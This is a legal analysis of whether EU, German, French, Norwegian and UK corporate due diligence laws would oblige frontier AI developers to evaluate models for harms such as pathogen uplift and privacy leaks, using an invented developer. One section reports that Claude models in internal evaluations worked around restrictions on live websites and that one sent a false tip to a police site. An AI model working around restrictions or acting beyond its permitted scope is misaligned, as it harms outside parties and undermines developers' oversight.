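The subscriber is almost certainly not a business partner and is not distributing anything, so the directive's reach depends on whether the death would arise from the developer's own operations. The developer chose the training data and the safeguards, and its computers generated the instructions. But unlike disclosing a diagnosis, which itself violates privacy, providing the instructions does not itself violate the right to life. The subscriber still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and decide to kill.

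The annex's example of an abuse of the right to life is a death that security guards cause "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company". So a company can have to answer for a killing by somebody else if its own failure of control led to it. The guards can be "private or public", so they need not be the company's employees, but they are protecting its property or staff. A subscriber is acting entirely for himself, and no company controls its subscribers the way it can control guards.

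The directive's purpose favours the broader reading. The directive treats harm to life as especially severe and puts the most severe harm first, so it would be strange for it to leave out the worst harm a product could cause. The broader reading also would not make a developer responsible for every crime committed with its model, because Recital 19 describes the main duties as "obligations of means". The developer would have to take appropriate measures but not guarantee that they succeed.

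Even so, the narrow reading is stronger in this case. The user's independent crime comes between the developer's actions and the death, Article 10 does not mention harm caused jointly with outsiders, and the legislators declined a request to include risks of this kind. The Resource Centre had argued in its letter that a law covering use could deal with unforeseen risks, giving the example that before 3D printing was invented, no lawmaker worried about people printing unregistered guns at home. Recital 35 mentions epidemics, but only as a result of environmental degradation.

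A court that nevertheless favoured the broader reading would probably look at how much the model's help mattered, as under the OECD's test for contributing to a harm, and an uplift study would be relevant evidence. The court would also ask whether the developer had weakened or omitted safeguards that its competitors used, because that would be the developer's own choice.

Governments could remove the doubt when they write the directive into national law. The 2026 amendments stop them from diverging on the core duties but not on the definitions in Article 3, and the preamble lists definitions among the provisions that national law may make stricter. Member states may also adopt more specific rules for particular products or services. One country could therefore add the use of AI models to its definition of the chain of activities. But each developer answers to a single member state, so a stricter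 definition in Spain would not bind a developer supervised in Ireland. For a non-EU company, that state is usually the one where it has a branch or its largest EU sales. In its 2031 review, the Commission must consider whether to revise the definition for the whole EU.

### Harm during the developer's own tests

A model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders a false tip, which the site marked as spam.

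The directive does not apply yet, but it would cover similar incidents after July 2029 if the developer was large enough. The developer's staff run its model for its own purposes, so under any interpretation these are the company's own operations. It would not matter that the websites were American because, as the Commission explains, the duty does not depend on where a company operates.

Anthropic called the tip's impact minimal, and a spam message that names nobody wastes a little police time without abusing a human right. If a similar tip named a real person and the police believed it, it could damage that person's reputation and lead to an arrest, which would engage two of the rights listed in the annex. Since potential harm counts, a supervisor could ask about that risk even though this tip did no damage. It would want to know what the model could reach, which restrictions it had got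 around before, and how quickly the staff noticed. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip about two months later.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Article 10 lists this kind of change to a company's own operations.

This part of the directive would still apply to developers that hire outside testers. A firm that evaluates a model before release is helping to develop the product or service, so it probably belongs to the upstream part of the chain. If its tests let a model act freely on a hospital's real network, any harm to patients would be covered, and the developer would have had to consider that risk when it arranged the tests.

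## Would the EU duty to identify risks require a developer to test its model?

The directive would probably require a frontier developer to run some tests if the harm in question falls within its scope. But no article mentions testing, and a developer whose existing evidence looked reassuring could reasonably argue that an assessment based only on documents and expert opinion is enough. The duty to check that safeguards work is clearer than the duty to find out what a model can do.

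Arden is an invented American developer with 3,000 employees and €2.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU. Its only EU branch is in Dublin, so Ireland supervises it. In October 2029 Arden plans to release a new model through an online interface that lets other businesses send requests to the model on Arden's servers. A year earlier, it ran an uplift study on its previous model and found that it gave volunteers no clear advantage in planning laboratory work. The new model scores much higher on science exams, and two of Arden's biologists are uneasy about how good its advice is. Nobody has tested whether it helps with pathogens. This example assumes that the directive covers leaks of personal data and, though this is doubtful, misuse by Arden's users.

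### Appropriate measures

The duties to identify, prevent and end harm all require a company to take "appropriate measures". Under Article 3 of the European Union's consolidated text, such a measure must be capable of achieving the aims of due diligence by dealing effectively with the harm. It must also be proportionate to the harm's severity and likelihood, and reasonably available to the company in the circumstances.

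This is a duty of effort, not of result. The preamble published by the Council of the EU notes that a company might be unable to stop some harm, such as harm that results from a state's intervention. Arden would therefore comply if it tested its model competently but missed a dangerous ability, and would be in breach if it neglected a test that the circumstances called for, even if nobody ever misused the model.

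Testing is a measure readily available to Arden, which owns the model, has the computers to run it and carried out a similar study a year ago. Unlike a retailer that wants to send an engineer into a supplier's factory, Arden needs no one's permission.

### Policy and identification (Articles 7 and 8)

Article 7 requires Arden to have a due diligence policy and to build due diligence into all its relevant policies and risk management systems, which would include whatever document sets the conditions for releasing a model. Arden must consult its employees and their representatives before it adopts the policy, which gives the two biologists a formal opportunity to raise their concerns. It must review the policy at least every 24 months and update it without undue delay after a significant change. Arden could commit in the policy to evaluating every new model, but Article 7 does not require it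 to.

Article 8 is the most relevant to testing, and the Omnibus I Directive rewrote its central paragraph. Companies previously had to map their operations and chains of activities. They must now do a scoping exercise, "based solely on reasonably available information", to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and then "carry out an in-depth assessment" in those areas.

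A scoping exercise has replaced the old mapping duty, but the in-depth assessment remains. The law firm Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* concludes that a scoping exercise is now sufficient, which is true only of the mapping duty. *Provisional agreement breakdown* (2025), a technical brief on the political deal, describes the identification duty as "broadly maintained".

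The word "solely" therefore limits only the scoping exercise. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending directive, the in-depth assessment should aim at "obtaining accurate and reliable information" about the harm, including its causes, severity and likelihood. Arden has no accurate information about how much its new model helps with pathogens, because nobody has measured it. Article 8 lets Arden draw on independent reports, digital tools and industry initiatives, but Arden would learn little about its own model from reports on other companies' models.

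The limit on the scoping exercise could still prevent a test indirectly. If the available information did not point to a danger, the developer would have no reason to assess that area in depth, and so no duty to test for it. A developer that had never looked for a danger could then cite its lack of evidence as a reason not to test for it.

Arden could hardly do this, because it already has the exam scores, the biologists' concerns and its earlier study, and it can read published evaluations of its competitors' models. Under Article 8, companies must also take account of risk factors at the level of their products and services. The preamble gives companies flexibility in judging what information is reasonably available, but it says this limit will generally rule out asking business partners for information. The limit is therefore mainly meant to spare suppliers from questionnaires, and it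 would be strange for Arden to use it to ignore what its own staff had said.

### Must a harm be both likely and severe?

Arden's lawyers might have a better argument in the phrase "most likely to occur and most severe", because an epidemic caused by a user would be extremely severe but, hopefully, very unlikely. A Council of the European Union document records a German statement, supported by the Netherlands, on a related provision about companies that find harms equally likely or equally severe in several areas. Germany argues that the likelihood and severity conditions must both be met, and that this reading fits the rest of the directive.

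Suppose Arden's analysts guess that biased answers will cause minor harm to 50,000 people a year, and that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an epidemic that kills a million people. If an area must be among both the most likely and the most severe, Arden would leave the epidemic off its list. If Arden instead multiplies likelihood by the number of deaths, the epidemic averages 100 deaths a year and belongs near the top.

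Multiplying severity by likelihood fits the directive better. An appropriate measure must be proportionate to both, which suggests weighing them together. The directive's first example of what makes an impact severe is harm to human life. The German statement concerns a narrower question and does not bind the EU's Court of Justice. The argument from likelihood is also partly circular, because an uplift study is one of the few ways Arden could improve its guess of the likelihood.

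### Prioritising, preventing and repairing harm (Articles 9 to 12)

If Arden can't deal with every harm at once, Article 9 allows it to start with the most severe and likely. Arden faces no penalty merely for leaving a less significant harm until later. But this permission applies only to harms that Arden has already identified, so it would not excuse a failure to look for them.

Article 10 requires Arden to prevent potential harms, or adequately mitigate those it cannot prevent. The duty extends to harms that "should have been" identified, so Arden could not escape it by skipping a test that an adequate assessment would have included. Where the measures are complex, Arden must write a prevention plan with timelines and "qualitative and quantitative indicators for measuring improvement". For the pathogen risk, an obvious indicator is how often expert testers get dangerous instructions past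 the safeguards.

Many of the measures listed in Article 10, such as contractual assurances and support for small firms, concern suppliers. Others suit a developer better, including changes to design and distribution practices. Arden could train the model to refuse more requests, filter its answers, or limit the biology functions to vetted laboratories.

If these measures fail, Article 10's last resort is to suspend business with a partner. It has no equivalent rule about withholding a company's own product. A supervisor could reasonably argue that delaying the release was the only appropriate measure left, but a law with a clear threshold for release would make that argument unnecessary.

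Once harm has happened, Article 11 requires Arden to end it or minimise its extent. If the new model revealed someone's diagnosis, Arden would have to block the answer quickly and perhaps retrain the model. If Arden caused the harm alone or jointly, Article 12 would also require it to provide a remedy, possibly including money. The remedy should restore the victim's earlier situation as closely as possible, in proportion to Arden's part in the harm. Once a secret is public, Arden could do little more than pay compensation.

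### Consultation and complaints (Articles 13 and 14)

When Arden gathers information about harm, draws up prevention plans or designs remedies, it must consult the people whose rights its model could directly affect. The 2024 text also mentioned consultation on monitoring indicators, but the Omnibus I Directive removed this, so Arden need not consult them on its choice of tests at the monitoring stage.

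Arden could consult patient groups about leaks of medical data, but it could not meaningfully consult everyone an epidemic might kill. Where effective engagement is not reasonably possible, Article 13 requires companies to "consult additionally with experts who can provide credible insights". For Arden, these would be biosecurity specialists, who might be content to read its documents. But they would probably ask how the model responds to requests for help with a pathogen, and Arden could not tell them.

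Under Article 14, people who have reasonable grounds to believe that a harm might affect them can complain to Arden. If the complaint is well founded, Arden must treat the harm as identified and act on it. Complainants can ask for reasons and, where the harm is severe, for a meeting with the company's representatives. It is unclear how this would work for an epidemic, which could affect anyone.

Anyone with information or concerns can also send a notification, anonymously if national law allows. One of the biologists could do this before the release, and an outside researcher who got dangerous instructions from the model could do it afterwards. A notification does not automatically count as identifying the harm, but Arden would struggle to claim later that it could not have known. Outsiders' tests could therefore become part of Arden's due diligence even if Arden had run no tests itself.

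### Monitoring and reporting (Articles 15 and 16)

Article 15 gives the clearest support for testing safeguards. Arden must periodically assess whether its measures are adequate and effective, using quantitative indicators where appropriate. It would have little evidence that a filter is effective if nobody had tried to defeat it.

The Omnibus I Directive lengthened the maximum interval between these assessments from 12 months to five years. Frontier developers release new models far more often than that, so assessments at that interval alone would come too late for most new models. But Arden must also reassess without undue delay after a "significant change", and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that new risks have arisen or may arise. The directive's 2024 preamble gives starting to produce new products as an example of a significant change. A much more capable model should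 qualify, though a small update might not.

These assessments come after a change, so Article 15 alone would not require tests before release. Any such requirement has to follow from Article 10, because a company can hardly prevent a potential harm if it starts looking for it only once customers have the product.

Article 16 requires an annual statement on the company's website, starting with the 2030 financial year. If Arden's accounts follow the calendar year, it could publish its first statement as late as December 2031, more than two years after the release. It might not have to publish one if it already reported under the EU's separate sustainability reporting rules. Either way, Arden must keep the documents that support its due diligence for at least five years, so a supervisor could ask for its test results and find out if there were none.

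### Could Arden comply with a desk study?

Suppose Arden's lawyers produce a 60-page assessment without running the model. The assessment reviews the scientific literature, summarises the previous uplift study and published evaluations of other models, and reports interviews with four biosecurity experts. It concludes that misuse is possible but unlikely, and recommends filters and checks on new customers.

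The lawyers would point out that Article 8 leaves the choice of method to the company and requires quantitative information only "where appropriate". Under the preamble, companies do not have to identify every harm, and a company that has fully complied faces no penalty for missing one. The Commission's 2026 questionnaire on its planned guidelines also supports the lawyers a little. It asks which methods are most useful for identifying harm and lists nine, including complaints, site visits, satellite monitoring and media reports. None of the nine involves testing the company's own product. But the question is about value chains, so it has little bearing on a company's own operations.

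A supervisor would reply that the lawyers had described the previous model and other companies' models, but not the one Arden was about to release. The assessment should provide accurate and reliable information, but four experts who had not used the model could only speculate about it. The previous study would be reassuring if the two models were similar, but the exam scores and the biologists suggest they are not.

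Companies in other industries already collect new data for this purpose. In its answers to the questionnaire, the German chemical industry association VCI lists tools for in-depth assessments, including analysis of data that sites report, "with ability to add new data collection". One of its indicators is the ratio of the predicted concentration of active ingredients in wastewater to the level at which scientists expect no effect. That level usually comes from laboratory tests. A drug company that estimated this risk without toxicity data would have trouble defending its assessment, and Arden is in a similar position.

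Arden could skip the capability tests if it assumed the model was dangerous and adopted strict safeguards from the start. It would still have to test the safeguards, as it would under the UN Principles.

The supervisor has the better case against Arden, because Arden already had information pointing to a specific and very severe danger. A developer could defend a desk study much more easily if its model were clearly weaker than others that had passed thorough tests. Between these cases, the result would depend on how the individual supervisor interpreted "appropriate". A supervisor could probably reject a token test, such as an afternoon of questions about viruses, as unreliable. But the directive sets no minimum number of volunteers, hours or attempts, so Arden could not know in advance how much testing would be enough.

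The duty would not require much of what people expect of an evaluation. Arden could test the model using only its own staff, set its own pass mark, keep the detailed results private and release the model without anyone's approval.

| Question | Answer for Arden under the directive | How close to a mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Arden is covered because of its EU turnover, whatever its model can do | Clear about the company, but not about the model |
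| For which harms? | Those that its scoping exercise finds most likely and most severe | Weak, because Arden does the scoping |
| When? | Before release by implication, then after significant changes and at least every five years | Partial |
| To what standard? | Appropriate measures that yield accurate and reliable information | Weak, with no method or minimum effort |
| Who checks? | The Irish supervisor can demand information and investigate, but has no express power to test the model | Partial |
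| What follows a failure? | Orders and fines are possible for inadequate due diligence, but a bad result does not automatically stop a release | Partial |

Under the working test for a mandate, a supervisor could argue that Arden broke the law on the day of the release by omitting a pathogen test. The supervisor would have to show that the available evidence called for an in-depth assessment and that no such assessment could have been adequate without a pathogen test. If the law explicitly required that test, the supervisor would not have to show either.

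### What the Commission's guidelines could add

The Commission could settle much of this without new legislation. Article 19 requires it to issue guidelines on how companies should carry out due diligence, including how to identify harm and assess the risks of products and services.

The European Commission opened a consultation on 12 June 2026 and plans to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). The consultation was due to close on 24 July, but Business and Human Rights Centre's *CSO partners including BHRC and ProDESC contribute to CSDDD guidelines consultation* (2026) reports that it ran until 14 August. The legal deadline for the general guidelines is 26 July 2027. The amended directive sets no deadline for sector-specific guidance, which is the most natural place for rules about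 AI models.

The guidelines could state that an in-depth assessment of a frontier model normally includes tests before release, with safeguards off to measure dangerous abilities and on to measure resistance to misuse. They could also list the harms to test for and the changes that call for new tests. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches a consultation to prepare practical guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to issue a communication, a type of document that does not bind courts. Arden could therefore use another method, but it would have to explain why that method was as good. In *EU CSDDD Commission consults on implementation guidelines*, Linklaters expects the guidelines to also matter in national court proceedings over breaches.

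The Commission has shown little sign so far of considering this. Its questionnaire covers satellites and drones as tools for due diligence, but not AI models as a source of harm. Groups on different sides have at least raised the subject of products. FIDH asked for company policies to account for the risks of products and services, and VCI wanted examples of harm, especially the most severe kinds, for categories of products and services.

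VCI also made requests that would weaken the case for testing. It wants the guidelines to set out principles instead of detailed requirements, and to protect companies from enforcement when they assess severity in good faith on reasonably available information. This protection would extend the limit on information that already applies to the scoping exercise to much of the in-depth assessment. VCI asked the Commission to confirm that making and selling a product does not count as causing the harm that people outside the chain of activities do with it. If the Commission agreed, Arden would have little reason under the directive to test for pathogen risks, though it might still have to test for leaks of personal data.

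Human rights groups have concentrated on the general quality of the guidelines. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) announced a submission the group had filed on 23 July. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) argues that much of the detail that will decide whether the directive works is now left to the guidance. It focuses mainly on workers, purchasing and conflict zones, but it also wants the guidelines to stay anchored to the UN Principles and the OECD Guidelines. That would make it easier for the Commission to borrow the testing examples in the OECD's AI guidance.

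By 31 March 2029, the Commission must also adopt binding rules on what the annual statements contain. These rules could require developers to describe the tests behind their assessments. A developer that had run no tests would then have to say so publicly, but the rules would not require it to run any.

### What national law could add

Article 8 is one of the core duties from which member states can't diverge, so they can't add a general duty to test. But they can still adopt rules on specific products, and according to the preamble to the Omnibus I Directive, this freedom matters particularly for "emerging specific risks". That description would fit well a national rule requiring developers to test, before release, whether their general-purpose AI models can help with biological weapons.

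A national testing duty would need careful wording, because the preamble allows national rules on specific sectors of activity but not rules that regulate due diligence in an entire sector, and the two are hard to tell apart. A duty to test a defined type of model for named dangers would be more likely to be allowed than a duty on the whole AI industry to test its products. Legislators would also have to make the rule compatible with the EU AI Act, which has its own testing duty for the most capable models. Only a rule in Ireland's version of the directive would affect Arden.

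## Do the German, French and other national laws go further?

Norway's act goes somewhat further than the EU directive towards covering harm done by a model's users, and so does France's on paper. Germany's act stops well short of the directive. None of the three mentions testing a model, and the British government has published too little of its plan to show whether a British bill would mention it.

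### Germany's closed list

Suppose Arden's branch were in Munich instead of Dublin and employed 1,200 people, enough for the LkSG to apply. According to the government FAQ from CSR in Deutschland, a foreign company with such a branch must consider the supply chains it controls worldwide, so the duty would extend to Arden's work in America. A German subsidiary would have a much narrower duty, covering only its own business and its suppliers. Its American parent's work would be covered only if the parent supplied it with goods or services.

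Section 2 of the German act defines a human rights risk as a "sufficient probability" that a violation of one of 12 prohibitions is imminent. Eight concern work, including child labour, forced labour, unsafe workplaces, discrimination and withholding a living wage. Three deal with pollution and excessive water use, the taking of land, and violence by security guards whom the company fails to control. The EU directive's annex lists the rights to life and privacy, but these 11 prohibitions protect those rights only in the situations they cover.

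The twelfth prohibition is a catch-all clause. It covers an act, or a failure to act in breach of a duty, that can directly impair a protected right in a particularly serious way. The conduct must be obviously unlawful on a reasonable assessment of the circumstances. The protected rights come from conventions in the law's annex, including the UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so life and privacy qualify.

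If a subscriber makes a pathogen with the model's help, his crime is obviously unlawful, but he is neither part of Arden nor one of its suppliers, so the residual clause would have to apply to Arden's own decision to release an untested model. That decision does not endanger anyone's life directly, because the subscriber still has to make and use the weapon. It would be obviously unlawful only if another law required Arden to test first. The EU AI Act requires this for the most capable models, so a developer that skipped the test might also breach the residual clause. In that case, the LkSG would only give a second authority a reason to object to the breach of an existing duty.

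A model that reveals someone's diagnosis fits the clause better, because the disclosure itself impairs privacy. Arden could still argue that nothing about it was obviously unlawful, since lawyers disagree about when a developer may train on personal data from the web.

The requirement of a "sufficient probability" is another obstacle. In the earlier example, Arden's analysts put the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 10,000 a year, which few people would call sufficient. German police law uses the same expression for dangers to the public, and accepts a lower probability when the possible harm is worse. A supervisor could apply that rule here, but it would help only if the harm fell under one of the 12 prohibitions.

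The supply chain also ends too early to include misuse. Section 2(5) defines it as running from the extraction of raw materials "to the delivery to the end customer". Arden delivers its service when the model's answer reaches the customer, so what the customer then does with the answer falls outside the chain. The company's "own business area" is broad, covering any activity for creating and exploiting products and services. It therefore includes training and release and, arguably, the content of each answer up to delivery. This is another reason the law is more likely to cover the leaked diagnosis than the weapon.

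The LkSG's timetable would suit model evaluations much better than its list of harms. Section 5 requires a risk analysis every year, and another whenever the company must expect its risks to change significantly, for example because of new products. Section 6 requires a yearly check that preventive measures work, while the amended EU directive allows up to five years between routine assessments. A new frontier model would probably trigger a fresh analysis, but Arden would have to analyse only the risks the act recognises.

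Arden would also have considerable freedom in how it did so. Under the FAQ, authorities are to judge a decision by the situation when it was made. A company that plausibly weighed the statutory criteria, such as severity and its own influence, has done enough even if a violation follows. The FAQ refers companies to OECD guidance on minerals, farming, clothing and finance. It was last updated in November 2025, three months before the OECD published its AI guidance, but the list is open enough for a supervisor to consult that too.

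### The people who build models, and the employers who use them

The LkSG covers the work behind a model fairly well. If Arden hires a firm in Nairobi to label data, the firm is a direct supplier, and Arden must include it in the yearly risk analysis. If that firm subcontracts the work, Arden has to act only if it has actual indications of a possible violation. The FAQ's examples include reports of poor human rights conditions in the region and the supplier being in a high-risk sector.

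Such reports are easy to find. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's state-owned development agency, cites a journalist's finding that OpenAI paid Kenyan moderators less than $2 an hour for psychologically taxing work. It also reports that Meta moved its moderation to Ghana after Kenyan moderators organised, leaving more than 180 people without recourse. heise's *Just don't look* cites an Oxford University study that put click workers' average pay at $2.15 an hour. Depending on local rules, pay this low may breach the prohibition on withholding a living wage, and the mental strain could fall under the prohibition concerning workplace safety.

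Many labellers are freelancers who find small tasks on an online platform, so it is less clear whether they belong to anyone's supply chain. An earlier study by GIZ (2023) concluded that they can, treating the relationship between worker and client as either close to employment or a purchase from a supplier, depending on the task. A developer may still find it hard to identify these workers because, according to heise, the agencies that offer the jobs resell the data and keep their contracts with AI companies secret. Participants in GIZ's African consultation also knew little about European due diligence laws, so few workers are likely to use a complaints channel in Munich.

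The act also applies to hardware. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and mines in Chile or the Democratic Republic of Congo, can be indirect suppliers of a developer that buys chips. A data centre whose water use left its neighbours without safe drinking water could come under the prohibition on excessive water consumption.

These duties could affect how Arden runs an evaluation. People who grade a model's answers about torture or child abuse face much the same strain as content moderators. The LkSG would require Arden to consider the graders' health, but not to commission the evaluation.

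A customer might have to test the model, however. Suppose a German retailer with 4,000 employees uses Arden's model to sort job applications. One of the 12 prohibitions covers unequal treatment in employment on grounds such as ethnic origin, and hiring takes place in the retailer's own business area. Its yearly analysis should therefore consider whether the model marks down applicants with foreign names, and the obvious way to find out is to submit the same application under two names. If the retailer found a violation in its German business, section 7 would require it to end the violation, whereas it may be enough to minimise a violation at a direct supplier.

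This is the strongest argument for a model test under the LkSG, but the duty falls on the employer and covers only that use. The retailer would also have to treat Arden as a direct supplier. It might ask Arden for bias results, but Feld (2026) reports in *Leading the Way or Crossing the Line* that the LkSG led companies to send their suppliers undifferentiated questionnaires, so Arden may well receive a standard form about child labour instead.

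### The German reform

The LkSG remains in force until a new law replaces it. According to CSR in Deutschland's *Supply Chain Act*, the replacement will be a law on international corporate responsibility that transposes the EU directive with little bureaucracy.

The German government wants to ease the present act before replacing it. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2025), an alliance of campaign groups, objects that the amending bill would sharply limit sanctions and abolish the reporting duty. According to the bill's explanation, published as a Bundestag document, the new law is to replace the act seamlessly. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* (2026) reports that the Bundestag gave the bill a reading in January 2026 but had not voted on it by 19 August.

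In July 2026 Germany's governing parties agreed to transpose the directive one-to-one, and ZDFheute reports that they planned to do so in autumn 2026. The German thresholds would then match the EU's and cover about 150 companies, according to the taz newspaper article *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026). The Social Democrats had resisted this but could not persuade their coalition partners.

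The campaigners dispute that Germany may cut back so far, because the directive has a clause against weakening existing national protection. In a legal opinion they commissioned on how such clauses affect the 2026 changes, Grabosch (2026) concludes that Germany must adapt the LkSG extensively by 26 July 2028, and that some of the directive's rules set a minimum while others must be followed exactly. Even if the clause kept smaller companies in scope, it would not add any harm from AI models to those the law covers.

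The replacement would probably be an improvement for frontier models, even though it weakens the law for most companies. The directive's list of harms includes life and privacy, and its residual clause requires foreseeability, whereas the German one requires obvious unlawfulness. The directive also covers potential harm even when no violation is imminent. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2026) accepts that the weakened directive would correct some deficits of the LkSG, though it is discussing the law in general rather than frontier models. However, Arden would no longer have to repeat its analysis every year.

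A strict one-to-one transposition would also rule out any German addition, such as a duty to test models for help with biological weapons.

### France's wider wording

The French act requires "reasonable" measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, people's health and safety, and the environment. It has no list of prohibitions. It covers only harm that results from the activities of the company, the companies it controls, or subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established commercial relationship.

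Arden would come under this act only if it had a large French subsidiary, but a French telecoms group with 60,000 employees that trains a frontier model and sells access to it would be covered. The group would have a duty to deal with serious harm that results from its own activities, which the act does not limit to buying, employing or manufacturing. Releasing a model is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word. An epidemic is plainly a serious harm to health, and the act refers to the health and safety of "persons", not just workers.

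The French act also avoids one objection to the broad reading of the EU directive, that this reading would make the directive's list of downstream activities almost pointless. The French act has no such list, so a judge could include a product's effects without making any other provision redundant.

The group's lawyers would reply that the harm must *result from* the company's activities, and that a murderer's decision breaks that connection. They could add that the act names subcontractors and suppliers but not customers, so parliament cannot have meant companies to monitor their customers. Parliament was also responding to the collapse of a clothing factory, and reading the act to cover every dangerous product would turn it into a general product safety law.

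The second of these arguments is the weakest. The act doesn't mention customers, so the group need not investigate them, but that doesn't excuse it from examining its own decision to release the model. The argument about the murderer is much stronger, and a judge might well accept it if the model gave only minor help. If an uplift study had shown that the model made a deadly attack several times as likely to succeed, the judge could more easily find that the harm resulted partly from the release. If a model disclosed medical records, the group could dispute little except whether the harm was serious.

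Even on the broad reading, the act would require testing only indirectly. The vigilance plan must include a way to check whether its measures work, and the group could hardly check its safeguards against misuse without testing them. But the only regular assessments the act specifically requires are of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers. The act also doesn't tie any of its duties to a product launch. The group publishes its plan and a report on its implementation once a year, so the first public account of a model released in March might not appear until the following spring.

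France must amend its act to transpose the directive. It could probably keep its open-ended description of harm, because the directive allows stricter national rules on definitions, though not on its core duties. French law might then cover a broad range of harms and also require the directive's in-depth assessment, which would make it a better basis for evaluations than the current act or the directive alone.

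### Norway's duty and the right to ask

Norway's Transparency Act requires companies to carry out due diligence in line with the OECD Guidelines. It protects decent working conditions and internationally recognised human rights, including those in the two main UN covenants. A company must identify actual and potential harm that it has caused or contributed to, or that is directly linked to its operations, products or services through its supply chain or business partners.

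Feld describes the Norwegian act as covering relevant suppliers and business partners across the full value chain, which is more than the French and German acts cover. But the act defines a business partner as someone who supplies the company, so Arden's customers are not business partners either. The part on harms that a company causes or contributes to has no such limit. If Arden sold its model in Norway and owed tax there, it would have to consider whether releasing the model might contribute to a death, even if someone else directly caused it.

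The OECD's AI guidance explains how to apply the Guidelines that the act makes binding. Norway's Consumer Authority, which supervises the act, could therefore reasonably use the guidance's advice on foreseeable misuse and red-teaming to decide whether Arden had looked hard enough.

Arden could fairly reply that the OECD published the AI guidance more than three years after the act took effect and does not intend it as a guide to legal compliance. Arden could also point out that the act's stated purpose is to promote respect for human rights "in connection with the production of goods and the provision of services", which suggests a concern with how companies make things. This point is less persuasive for a hosted model, since answering a subscriber's question is itself providing a service.

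Norway's law also gives the public a right that the others don't. Anyone can write to a covered company and ask how it deals with actual and potential harm, including harm connected with a particular product or service. The company must normally answer within three weeks, or within two months if the request is unusually large. A Norwegian journalist could ask Arden what it had done about the risk that its new model helps people make pathogens. Arden would have to say it had tested the model, describe what it had done instead, or identify a ground for refusing.

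The requests a company may refuse include those that are too vague, are clearly unreasonable or concern competitively sensitive information. Arden would probably use the last of these grounds to withhold detailed results, though not to conceal an actual harm to fundamental human rights that it knew about. The right also covers only information about how the company handles a risk, so the journalist could not demand the test data. Companies may also answer in generalities. Feld reports that companies in Norway, as in Germany, have used undifferentiated questionnaires and passed their duties down the supply chain.

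### The British plan

The British government's plan would require covered businesses to look for human rights abuses and exploited labour in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to deal with what they find. The minister, Sarwar, said that the duty would apply to services across the United Kingdom and to goods in Great Britain. Including services matters for AI because most people use frontier models as an online service.

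The statement also clarifies that the £350 million threshold applies to worldwide turnover for British businesses, but only to UK turnover for foreign ones. A large foreign developer can still meet it easily. At $1.30 to the pound, the threshold is about $455 million, or roughly 4 per cent of what Anthropic may have earned outside the United States in the first nine months of 2026. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, has its headquarters in London, so the law may treat it as a British business.

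The word "operations" raises the same question as "own operations" in the EU directive, and the statement leaves it open. Sarwar did not mention AI, what customers do with a product, or whether victims could sue. The planned power to withdraw goods made with forced labour suggests that the government is thinking mainly of suppliers.

The effect of the promised alignment with the UN and OECD standards will depend on the bill. If Parliament copied Norway and required due diligence in accordance with the OECD Guidelines, the OECD's AI guidance would become relevant to British law. If it copied Germany and listed prohibited labour practices, developers would have to examine how their data labellers are treated but could ignore almost everything their models do. Parliament could also pass a short general duty and leave the detail to the guidance hub the government plans to set up on its website.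 An official could then add a page on model evaluations without new legislation, but companies would not have to follow it.

Campaigners have not yet pressed the point about AI. The Corporate Justice Coalition (2026) called for the bill to cover a broad range of human rights, which would help, but none of its five headline demands concerns AI. It also criticised the plan for excluding the public sector. A police force that used a model to monitor protesters would have no duty under the plan, although the company that sold it access might.

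### Which law comes closest?

| Law | Harms that count | Harm by a model's users | When the company must look | Best legal basis for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, LkSG | 12 prohibitions, mostly about work | Almost entirely outside | Every year, and when new products change the risk | An employer's duty to look for discrimination in its own hiring |
| France | Any serious harm to rights, health, safety or the environment | Arguable if it results from the release | No fixed moment; yearly report | The duty to check whether safeguards work |
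| Norway | Internationally recognised human rights and decent work | Arguable if the developer contributes to it | Regularly, in proportion to the risk | The OECD Guidelines, read with the AI guidance |
| UK plan | Human rights abuses and labour exploitation | Unsettled | Unsettled | The promise to follow UN and OECD standards |
| EU directive | A list that includes life and privacy, plus a residual clause | Probably outside if the user commits a crime | After significant changes, and at least every five years | An in-depth assessment with accurate and reliable information |

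Norway's act comes closest to requiring evaluations for the most severe harms. Like the French act, it describes harm in open-ended terms, but it also refers to a standard that now has detailed advice on AI testing. It can apply to much smaller developers than the French act, which currently covers none of the leading developers.

The EU directive is still the better law for risks clearly within its scope, such as leaks of personal data, because it has firmer rules on the quality of assessments. Norway's act requires due diligence in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the harm, and lets the company choose the method. The Consumer Authority could therefore tell Arden that ignoring the pathogen risk was unacceptable, but would find it harder to explain why a desk study was not enough.

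## How well are due diligence laws enforced?

Authorities and courts have enforced the due diligence laws slowly and mildly, mostly by examining documents. By late summer 2025, Germany's supervisor had closed 46 complaint cases without issuing any orders or fines. French judges have been stricter, but they did not award damages until nine years after parliament passed the law. The leading cases concern postal subcontractors, cosmetics workers and a staffing agency. A frontier model evaluation would be much harder to judge.

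### Germany's complaints, checks and fines

Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) supervises compliance with the LkSG. It opens checks on its own initiative or after a complaint. Many of the figures below come from an answer the federal government gave to members of parliament in October 2025 (Bundesregierung, 2025). The rest come from a second answer, *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), including the 2024 figure, which Green members quoted from BAFA's annual report.

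| What the figures count | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies the LkSG covers | About 5,200 |
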